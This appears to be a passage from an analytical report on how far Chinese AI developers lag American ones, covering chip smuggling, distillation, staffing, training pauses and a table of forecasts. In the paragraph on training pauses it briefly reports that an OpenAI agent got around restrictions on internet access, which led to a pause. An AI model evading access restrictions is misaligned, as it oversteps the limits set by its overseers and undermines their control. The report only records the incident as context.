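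The gap in autumn 2026 offers one partial test. If training costs kept rising at their earlier rate, the largest American runs passed $1 billion that spring. A gap of six to seven months in the autumn would then be evidence against the idea that Chinese developers fall sharply behind as soon as runs reach $1 billion, but only weak evidence about runs costing $10 billion. The gap would not test the idea at all if no American developer had yet released a model that cost $1 billion to train.

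### What else affected the gap

Chinese developers still had the H800s they bought before the 2023 rule. They also had smuggled and rented chips, which made up about half of their estimated supply in April 2026. Losing those chips would have added about three months to the seven-month lag, so strict enforcement might have produced a lag of ten months or more.

Some of this cushion remains after the November rule. According to Mint, many H200s are said to be stockpiled in Hong Kong. Beijing could ease the shortage by letting them into the mainland.

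Distillation may have shortened the lag by more than smuggling and renting did. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A threefold cut would shorten the lag by about five months. Distillation also takes little data, since researchers have used around 4 billion tokens to distill DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

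The savings from distillation have limits. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34%. Epoch AI also notes that a developer still needs to do its own reinforcement learning to build a strong reasoning model, and that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but be less capable overall.

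The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. That is plausible, because the safeguards on public versions of American models would leave a Chinese developer with fewer useful answers about hacking to copy. But K3 might also have been weak at hacking because Moonshot put less effort into that skill.

American developers sometimes hold back their best models, so comparisons of released models can understate their lead. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before release and a Chinese company releases its equivalent as soon as it is ready, the real lag is three months longer than the measured one. Epoch AI lists both this and tuning to public benchmarks as reasons its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too low.

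Even with equal access to chips, Chinese developers would probably have been somewhat behind because of differences in staffing and pay. Qian points out that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, and that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones. Epoch AI finds a smaller pay gap for junior researchers, who earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living.

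American developers paused some of their training in 2026, which will make the next measurements of the gap harder to interpret. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

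A pause shortens the measured lag only after a delay. Suppose American models stop improving for a month while Chinese models, six months behind, keep their usual pace. The lag stays at six months until the Chinese models reach the level where the American models stopped, and then falls to five. The autumn pauses would therefore shorten the lag in the spring of 2027 or later, around the time the November rule should begin to lengthen it, so the two effects could partly cancel out.

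### Forecasts of the gap

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), then at Alibaba | 20% chance or less that a Chinese company leapfrogs OpenAI and Anthropic in three to five years | A guess on the spot at a conference |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI | The gap is unlikely to narrow much in two to three years | Export controls and slow growth in domestic chip production |
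| May 2026 | Anthropic | An American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Assumes that governments stop both illicit computing and distillation |
| June 2026 | Elon Musk | A Chinese model as good as Fable 5 in early 2027 | A reply on X |
| June 2026 | Tang Jie, Z.ai | Sooner than that | A reply on X, just after his company released a model |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | A gap of up to nine months | Adds the effect of limits on distillation to an earlier estimate |

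Lin's forecast, which Mint reported, was about overtaking the American leaders, not the size of the gap. It is compatible with a constant lag, since a follower that is always six months behind never overtakes. His team's experience with a shortage of compute gives his guess some support, but he didn't derive it from data.

Epoch AI gave more reasoning than the other forecasters. It concluded that developers with a tenth of the compute probably could not close the whole gap by inventing better methods, copying their rivals' methods or training on the outputs of their rivals' models. It was less certain beyond the next two to three years, because China might be making many more chips by then. It also warned that automated AI research could widen the gap.

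Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so Musk's forecast implies a lag of roughly seven to ten months, and Tang's implies a shorter one. Fable 5 will be seven months old on 9 January 2027, so independent tests of the next Chinese models should soon show which forecast was closer, but they will come too early to show the effect of the November rule.

The nine-month figure has a weaker basis than its precision suggests. Tom's Hardware started from a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and it gives no calculation for the increase to nine. Nine months would put China only two or three months further behind than the six to seven months that the same article attributes to Epoch AI.

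Mint expected the restrictions to hurt most over the following year, but gave no figure. Smaller companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai have to keep releasing new models to raise money, so a delay could threaten their survival. If some of them failed, the best remaining Chinese model might come from Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent, which have larger stocks of chips. China's lag behind the US could then grow by less than the delays at the start-ups.
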